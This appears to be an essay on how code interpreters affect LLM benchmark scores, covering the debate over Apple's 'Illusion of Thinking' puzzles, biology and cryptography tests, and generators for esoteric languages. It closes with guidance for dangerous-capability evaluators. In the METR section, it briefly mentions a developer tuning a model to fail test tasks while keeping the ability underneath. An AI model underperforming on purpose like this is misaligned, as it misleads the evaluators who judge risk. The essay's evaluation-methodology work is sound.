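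Scores often differ by a few points between harnesses. On FrontierBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% in OpenAI's Codex harness and 37.5% when Anthropic ran it in mini-SWE-agent. A three-point gain after adding tools is therefore weak evidence that the tools helped if the harness also changed.

**Memorized answers.** If a model remembers the answer to a problem, it doesn't need to calculate it, so an interpreter doesn't help. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reports that models scored lower on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although human contestants scored higher. One possible reason is that the older problems were in the training data.

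Web search can inflate the measured gain, because the model may find the answer online. For Humanity's Last Exam, both OpenAI and Anthropic blocked certain sites, had another model look for suspicious searches, and counted the affected answers as wrong. Using new problems prevents a model from recalling the answers, but it may still recall a method, such as a memorized program for solving Sudoku.

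Training a model to use tools can weaken its ability to reason in text, as it did on BeyondAIME. The model's score without an interpreter then understates what a model trained to reason in text could do, which makes the gain from tools look too large. The gains for o3 and o4-mini may be overstated for the same reason. Checking this requires a separately trained text model, which usually only the developer can provide.

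### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published a test of models working without tools, which started a public argument about whether reasoning models can reason. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. They tested several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with about 25 attempts at each size and limits of up to 64,000 tokens.

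The best-known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, has to move from the first of three pegs to the third. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. To move N disks, a player moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk across, and then moves the other N − 1 on top of it. If M(N) is the number of moves, then

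M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1, which gives M(N) = 2ᴺ − 1.

A program for this takes only a few lines:

```python
def hanoi(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
        print(n, start, goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, goal, start)

hanoi(10, 0, 2, 1)
```

The models Apple tested had to write out every Tower of Hanoi move instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight, and beyond a certain size every attempt failed. Near that point the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

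#### The output limit

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test had confused reasoning with typing. Lawsen, who credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, estimated that each move takes about ten tokens:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
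| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | About 10.5 million |

The full solution for 13 disks doesn't fit within the 64,000-token limit, yet Apple had tested up to 20. The team later removed all sizes above 12. But the limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where listing the moves takes only 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggests instead that models choose to stop early. In one replication on social media, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

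The output limit may explain some short answers, but not wrong moves near the beginning. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first error typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports a Tower of Hanoi test, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, in which no answer reached the limit.

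A small, constant error rate per move would be enough to produce this sharp collapse, with no special barrier at nine disks. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so if every move has the same chance of being right, an extra disk roughly squares the chance of a perfect solution. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks. Squaring this gives about 3% for nine disks, and at that rate about two in five sets of 25 attempts would contain no success.

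Still, the error rate varied with the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, even though the shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the puzzle for ten. For some reason, the model did worse on the same moves when the puzzle was larger.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the role of length directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by having Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle in short stages, with a few moves per request. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. Working in stages adds a difficulty, because the model has to work out from the position alone how far the solution has come. Even so, the result makes it hard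 to attribute every failure to the output limit.

#### The puzzle without a solution

In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Apple used a three-person boat for puzzles with more than three pairs. With a boat of that size, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the models scored zero on those puzzles.

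A short search program could have shown before the test that the puzzle with six pairs has no solution. Each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 positions, and the program can search all of them for a legal route to the goal.

Apple's revised paper covers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues note that models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, although three pairs need only 11 crossings. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' version. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

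The puzzle with 100 pairs is easy to solve when the boat holds four. Two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back, until all 100 pairs are across after 197 crossings. This pattern is safe because everyone stays with their own agent. The model only has to repeat it, whereas the smaller boat requires planning. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had also argued.

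Lawsen raised a similar objection about Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the grader accepted any valid one, which is much easier to find.

#### The puzzles with Python

Lawsen asked several models for a function that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens per answer, but says he ran too few trials for firm statistics. In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) ran a larger test on all four puzzles. They compared plain text answers with three methods. In the first, the model wrote a program and Python ran it once. In the second, the model wrote a program and worked through it in text. The third gave the model a scratchpad, which let it save notes and continue its answer over up to five requests.

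These are some of the results for DeepSeek-R1 and for Qwen 3 with its reasoning mode off, as successes out of five:

| Puzzle | R1, text | R1, scratchpad | R1, Python | Qwen 3, text | Qwen 3, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Hanoi, 9 disks | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Hanoi, 13 disks | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Checker Jumping, 3 of each colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
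| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| River Crossing, 5 pairs | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks World, 7 blocks | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Blocks World, 13 blocks | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

The Tower of Hanoi result is the clearest. All four models tested solved every size with Python, but none solved nine disks when they had to work through their own programs in text. The benefit therefore came from running the program rather than writing it. The scratchpad didn't help with nine disks either, which is further evidence that lack of space was not the main problem.

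The results on the other puzzles are harder to interpret. With Python, each model scored the same at every size of a given puzzle, probably because each of the five programs worked either for all sizes or for none. If so, a row of six results contains only five independent trials.

The River Crossing scores have a more serious problem. Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, yet they report four successes out of five for R1 with 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs, which can't be solved with those boats. Either the boat was larger or the grader accepted illegal crossings. Until someone determines which, the scores for three and five pairs are also in doubt.

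In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding into an empty space or jumping over one checker of the other colour. No model solved it by any method, even with three checkers of each colour. That version has seven squares and only 140 possible arrangements, which a simple program could search in a fraction of a second, so the fault must lie in the models' programs, the instructions or the grading. Song and colleagues, however, count the puzzle among the hard reasoning tasks that remain out of reach. The models also had only one run, so they couldn't use a bad output to repair the program. Allowing repeated runs might well change the result.

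#### What remains of the claim

The two sides often seemed to disagree about one ability when they had tested several:

| Test | What the model had to produce | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | Every move, in text | It can carry out a long procedure without a mistake |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | A few moves at a time | It can continue correctly from a given position |
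| Lawsen | A function that prints the moves | It knows the algorithm |
| Song and colleagues | A program that Python runs | It can turn the puzzle into working code |

The evidence still supports Apple's narrower finding that reasoning models from the first half of 2025 could not reliably carry out a few hundred Tower of Hanoi moves in text, even when given the algorithm and enough tokens. Another team found the same limit with a different model. Newer models can probably go further, since GPT-5 later kept a running total through more than 2,000 additions. *LEAD* (2026) continues this work without tools. Its models write down each move and the resulting position, so a badly chosen move can be distinguished from a mistake in tracking the disks.

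The evidence for the broader conclusion about barriers to reasoning is much weaker. Part of the original evidence came from puzzles that nobody could solve or write out in full. The Hanoi failures were failures to carry out a known method, so they don't show whether a model can find a method for a new problem.

Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on tools by comparing it with a mathematics exam, in which the teacher wants to see whether students understand integration and doesn't need the answer. That is a good reason to test models without tools. They also question whether a model that can't reliably carry out steps by itself could write complex code. The Hanoi results suggest that a model can do one without the other, since Qwen 3 never solved the seven-disk puzzle in text but wrote a working program for thirteen disks every time. However, that program appears in many textbooks, so the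 models may have remembered it. A fairer test of Shojaee and colleagues' argument would compare the models' text answers with their programs on an equally long puzzle that has no familiar solution.

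## Judging whether a missing skill still blocks a dangerous capability

If someone only needs the list of moves that solves the Tower of Hanoi, a model's failure to write it out matters little, because a short program can print it. Evaluators who use precursor tasks to judge whether a missing sub-skill blocks a dangerous project face the same problem, since a program might make up for the missing skill.

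### The argument from a missing sub-skill

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A dangerous task requires sub-skill S.
2. The model fails tests of S in text.
3. So the task is out of the model's reach.

The conclusion follows only if S means the same thing in both premises. But the task usually requires only a correct result, as with long calculations, while the test requires the model to write it out in text. If the model can write S as a program, an interpreter can supply the result.

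The system then needs a different set of skills:

| What the system has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Get the data into the program | The model miscopies a long string |
| Write the program | The program solves a slightly different problem |
| Run it | It takes too long, or a software library is missing |
| Read the output | The model misunderstands the result or ignores it |

A model can be good at all of these and still be bad at S in text. It can also fail at any of them, so the existence of a program for S doesn't show that the system can do S. GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, sometimes overrode a calculator's correct answer. The evaluator has to test the system with the interpreter.

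### Which sub-skills code can replace

Code can replace a sub-skill if someone can state in advance exactly what a program should do with its input. Many sub-skills meet this condition only in part:

| Sub-skill | Can code replace it? | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | Yes | Choose the numbers and operations |
| Searching many possibilities | Yes, if the search finishes in time | Define what counts as a solution |
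| Manipulating strings | Yes | Say which characters matter |
| Formal logic | Partly | Translate the problem, including its unstated assumptions |
| Reading figures | Partly | Recognise what the figure shows |
| Choosing the right model of a situation | Hardly | Think of the right explanation |
| Tacit judgement | Hardly | Notice what matters |

Formal logic is in the middle because a solver still depends on the model's translation of the problem. For figures, a program can enlarge part of a chart or measure the height of a bar, but the model has to identify which bar the question is about.

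Choosing a model of a situation means deciding which facts and causes belong in the calculation. Suppose a shop's sales fall in March. A program can calculate whether a seasonal pattern or a long-term decline fits the sales better. If the real cause is roadworks outside the shop, and the language model doesn't include them among the explanations to test, the program will select whichever of the two wrong explanations fits better.

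Tacit judgement is skill that people gain from experience and can't fully put into rules, like a baker's sense of when dough is ready. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a set of more than 1,900 biology research tasks, tries to test something similar. It asks models why expert panels excluded particular studies from 100 published reviews of medical evidence. The questions are open-ended because real studies often have problems that no checklist covers. A program could check each study's size or date, but not a flaw that nobody had thought to list.

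The categories change as people publish new software. Calculating the properties of a molecule takes specialist knowledge, but a model that knows the RDKit library can do much of it with a few function calls. An evaluator who classified a sub-skill two years ago should therefore check whether the classification still holds.

### Biology questions and cryptography puzzles

DNA sequences are a good test of string manipulation because they are long strings made up of four different letters. LAB-Bench, the 2024 predecessor of *LABBench2*, included a set of multiple-choice questions about them called SeqQA. Laurent and colleagues write that these questions were very hard for models at the time, partly because many of them require specialised software.

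Later that year, Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues at FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI for science, connected language models to the kinds of software that biologists use to handle sequences (*Aviary*, 2024). Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on SeqQA with the software than when it answered directly.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, are more useful for deciding how to test for a missing skill. With the software but no extra training, it solved only 1% of the questions. Narayanan and colleagues then trained it on 2,841 successful solutions from a larger model, and then for eight rounds on its own successes. The trained model matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet when both used the software. A majority vote over 32 attempts raised its accuracy to 86%, and one over 945 attempts raised it to 89%.

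As in the R1-Code-Interpreter project, testing the untrained model would not have shown most of what the tools could add. Part of the difficulty was reading the tools' output. For example, SeqQA counts sequence positions from 1 while the software counts from 0, so the model had to learn to convert between them.

Cost was no obstacle either. At the prices Narayanan and colleagues give, one attempt by the trained model cost about $0.00066, so 945 attempts at a question cost about $0.62. They estimate that a human expert's answer costs between $4 and $12.

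People had already written the software used in this experiment, so it doesn't show that the models could have written it themselves. *LABBench2* comes closer to testing a general interpreter. Laurent and colleagues ran recent models on new sequence questions with and without tools, mainly web search and code execution. Tools raised scores substantially and narrowed the differences between models. Laurent and colleagues think code execution was the likely reason, though they didn't test it separately from search.

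The benefit varied by question type and was largest for questions that depend on calculation. All models did worst when they had to find or change a specific part of a longer sequence, although this looks like an ideal job for code. Models also did very badly when they had to retrieve the sequence from a database themselves, and finding the right sequence became the main obstacle once code could handle the sequences.

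How the data reaches the program can matter too. On a set of tasks with long sequences, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did better with tools when the sequence was in a file than when it was in the prompt. A program can read a file directly, but a model may have to copy a sequence from the prompt into its code one token at a time. The set had only 14 tasks, so each task is worth about seven percentage points.

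A small study of cryptography puzzles separates Python from other tools. Iordache (2026), in *Measuring LLM Tool-Use Efficiency in Cryptographic Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, a bachelor's thesis, gave three models 15 puzzles from security competitions. Each model tried every puzzle three times under each condition, which makes 135 attempts per condition:

| Condition | Successful attempts | Puzzles solved at least once |
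|---|---|---|
| Text only | 7 (5.2%) | 2 of 15 |
| Python with its standard library | 58 (43.0%) | 9 of 15 |
| Python with any other software | 53 (39.3%) | 10 of 15 |

Iordache chose mostly puzzles for which tools seemed likely to help, so the gain would probably be smaller on a random selection. But the test may also understate what the models could do. Each attempt was limited to five minutes, and time ran out in 75 of the 77 failed attempts with standard Python and 55 of the 128 failed attempts in text. A longer limit could raise both scores, though the evidence doesn't show by how much.

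### Programs that write programs

Python is an obvious choice for the puzzles and sequence questions, but it can also replace a skill in less obvious ways. In *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), models had to solve 80 short programming problems in deliberately strange languages. They could solve all 80 in mainstream languages, but the best score in the strange ones was 11.2%. Adding examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points.

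One of these languages, Brainfuck, has eight commands, each a single symbol. A plus sign adds 1 to the current memory cell, a full stop prints the character whose code is in the cell, and `[-]` resets the cell to zero. The language has no variables or named functions. A program that prints "Hello" can consist of 520 symbols, of which 500 are plus signs, and one plus sign too many changes a letter. A model that writes this program directly has to count every one. It can avoid the counting with two lines of Python:

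```python
for letter in "Hello":
    print("[-]" + "+" * ord(letter) + ".", end="")
```

Python looks up each letter's character code and prints the right number of plus signs, so the model still has to understand Brainfuck but no longer has to write it.

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same problems to coding agents, which are models in a harness that lets them edit files, run commands and test their programs. Each agent could submit up to three solutions per problem, and a solution counted only if it passed six hidden tests. The strongest agents often wrote Python generators like the one above, although nothing in their instructions suggested it. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a generator that produced 24,500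 bytes, which passed.

Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% across four languages, and GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting averaged 99.7%. The gap between these scores and 11.2% isn't a pure effect of tools, since the two studies may have used different models and the agents also had several submissions. To measure the effect of generators, Sharma and colleagues forbade them. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80:

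| How the agent could write its solution | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| With a Python generator | 64 | 79 |
| With a JavaScript generator | 63 | 77 |
| With a Rust generator | 55 | 79 |
| Directly in Brainfuck | 27 | 29 |

The agents did almost as well with generators in other languages, so the benefit didn't depend on Python. Performance also fell sharply in Befunge-98, a language whose programs run in several directions across a grid.

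The ban may exaggerate the effect, however. Sharma and colleagues write that everything else stayed the same, but an appendix shows that they enforced the ban by removing the agents' access to the command line. The agents therefore also could not write test scripts or do side calculations in Python, which could explain part of the drop.

A high score on ordinary programming tests didn't predict whether an agent could cope. SWE-Bench Verified, a test on real software repairs, puts the six agents within seven points of each other:

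| Agent | SWE-Bench Verified (%) | Brainfuck (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest setting | 78.2 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 5.0 |

Sharma and colleagues then tried to help three of the weaker agents. They first gave them written advice, based on the work of Opus 4.6, to build a generator and test its output. In a second experiment they added a small library of Python helper code for building generators, with no solutions to any of the problems. These are the Brainfuck results, again out of 80:

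| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini lacked the skill to build the helper code, but a few files supplied that code. This matters for safety tests because users can share code. If one strong model or skilled programmer writes a useful library, weaker models may manage tasks that they failed when evaluators tested them without it.

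Haiku 4.5 barely improved even with the library. Sharma and colleagues also varied how often it could run its programs, from three times per problem to no limit, and it stayed near the bottom. An evaluator who assumed that tools would make up for its weakness in Brainfuck would have badly overestimated its ability.

### A worked example

How much an interpreter helps with a whole project depends on what else the project requires. An imaginary project, with invented numbers, has forty exact calculation steps and one difficult judgement, and it succeeds only if all of them are right. The model gets each step right 97% of the time when it calculates in text, and it gets the judgement right 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that all forty steps are right is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%.

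With an interpreter, the model writes a correct program 90% of the time, and a correct program runs without trouble 99% of the time. The calculation then succeeds about 89% of the time (0.90 × 0.99).

| | Calculation (%) | Judgement (%) | Whole project (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In text | 30 | 20 | 6 |
| With an interpreter | 89 | 20 | 18 |
| With a perfect calculator | 100 | 20 | 20 |

The interpreter triples the chance of success. An evaluator with a 10% alarm threshold would call the model safe after testing it without tools, but would raise the alarm after testing it with Python. However, no calculation tool can raise the chance of success above 20%, because the judgement is still wrong four times out of five.

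The 18% figure assumes that success in the calculation and success in the judgement are independent. A model that understands the project well might be better at both, in which case the successes would tend to occur together. With the same separate rates of 89% and 20%, the chance of getting both right could be anywhere from 9% to 20%, depending on how the two are related.

Repeated attempts can overcome this limit. If each attempt has an independent 18% chance of success, pass@10 is about 86%, compared with about 46% in text. However, repetition helps only if the judgement varies between attempts. A model that always makes the same misjudgement on four out of five projects can succeed on at most one in five, however often it tries.

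An evaluator can measure the limit directly by giving the model correct results for every calculation and testing whether it can finish the project. If it still fails nearly every time, better calculation won't make the project feasible, and the judgement is the better precursor task. In the example, perfecting the calculation would add only two percentage points to the 18%, while raising the judgement from 20% to 30% would add about nine.

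### What evaluators should do about tools

METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says in its example guidelines for elicitation that a test should measure what a model could do after a plausible amount of improvement by its users. It gives three reasons. First, someone might steal or modify the model, or its developer might release it openly. Second, a widely available model will have many users who try many different methods. Third, a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the test's particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability.

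Under the guidelines, evaluators should therefore provide the best tools available. At a minimum, the model should be able to reason in text, use a command line and see its output, and keep working on tasks too long for its context window. A command line normally gives access to an interpreter, so a tool-free test does not meet this minimum.

METR then has evaluators sort the remaining failures into three groups:

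| Group | Meaning | Example | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, whatever the task | A bug cuts off the instructions | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Tradeoff | Easy to fix for one task, but the fix may do harm elsewhere | The model calculates in its head when it could use code | Fix it during the test, or try to fix it on practice tasks and accept what remains |
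| Real | No obvious fix | The model makes errors in mental arithmetic that it can't avoid | Try to improve it on practice tasks, then accept what remains |

The same arithmetic error can therefore fall into either of two groups, depending on whether the model could have used code. For example, GPT-4o had an interpreter, so its multiplication errors would count as a tradeoff.

METR gives evaluators two ways to handle a tradeoff, and the choice can change the result. If a model calculates in text instead of using Python, evaluators can fix that failure during the test, or they can let the model practice and fail it if it continues. For a dangerous capability, the first option seems safer, because any user could tell the model to use Python, and that was enough to correct GPT-4o's errors.

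Evaluators should rerun the task with the interpreter rather than assume that the model would have succeeded. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that the method may overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat some failures as spurious. The results for Haiku 4.5 show how large such a mistake could be. METR also calls its guidelines informed guesses and says that it hadn't yet used them in a full evaluation or confirmed by experiment that the three groups are valid.

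Government testers were already giving models tools in 2024. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the American and British AI Safety Institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an agent on SeqQA before the model's release and reported 87% accuracy. By the end of the year, Narayanan and colleagues' small open model had reached about the same accuracy after training and voting. The institutes' score was therefore weak evidence of how large a model had to be to do well on these questions.

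METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. An evaluator who has only tested calculation without tools can't honestly declare this. Published scores with and without tools would help readers check, but few isolate the effect of the code interpreter. For example, the gap between Anthropic's two scores for Claude Opus 5 on Humanity's Last Exam also reflects web search. Readers could judge the risk much better if evaluators tested the sub-skills that a dangerous project requires and changed only whether the model had the interpreter.

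### The case for keeping tool-free tests

Tool-free tests are still useful for diagnosis. If a system fails with an interpreter, testing the model without one can help show whether it misunderstands the problem or writes bad code. But the tool-free result is useful for this only because the evaluator also has the result with tools. By itself, a failure without tools doesn't show whether the system would fail with an interpreter.

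Tool-free tests with fixed instructions and a fixed token limit make it easier to compare models over time, because a rising score with tools may only reflect a better harness. But they measure only the model's own ability, which may grow slowly while the danger grows quickly. Evaluators can also keep one old harness unchanged for comparison and use the best current one to judge risk.

Whether a tool-free test suits a product with no interpreter depends on who receives the output. A chatbot that can't run code can still write it, and the user can run the program on a laptop and paste the result back into the chat. A missing interpreter offers more protection when the model runs inside an automated system, where nobody can run its code. Even then, the tool-free result doesn't show what a stolen or openly released copy of the model could do, because whoever runs it can give it an interpreter.

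A tool-free test can also show what a developer would gain by withholding the interpreter. If a model fails without tools but succeeds with Python, restricting code execution might be a useful safeguard against a model acting by itself, but it would do much less against a person with a computer.

Success in text alone is much stronger evidence than failure. If a model reliably performs a sub-skill without tools, that sub-skill doesn't block the project, and there is no need to test it with an interpreter. Tools can lower a score, as a calculator did in the experiments with school word problems, so the evaluator should estimate what a system can do from the better of its results with and without tools.

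### A procedure for evaluators

These steps apply when a model has failed a tool-free test of a sub-skill that a dangerous task seems to require.

1. Write down the result that the task needs. If people could complete the task without this result, the failure has little bearing on the risk.
2. Ask whether a program could produce the result from data that the system could obtain. If a program could do only part of the work, treat that part as a separate sub-skill.
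3. Run the test again with an interpreter, data in files, generous time limits and several attempts. Include one run in which the model must use code and one with any helper code that a capable user could supply. If the model handles its tools badly, train it to use them.
4. Read the failed attempts. Fix bugs, timeouts and needless mental arithmetic, then rerun those attempts instead of counting them as successes.
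5. Give the model correct results for everything that code can replace and test the rest of the task. If it still fails across repeated attempts, the remaining judgement is the obstacle, and the claim that the task is out of reach should rest on that evidence.
6. Report the model version, tools, training, time limits and number of attempts with the conclusion. Repeat the test when a new model, harness or relevant software library appears.
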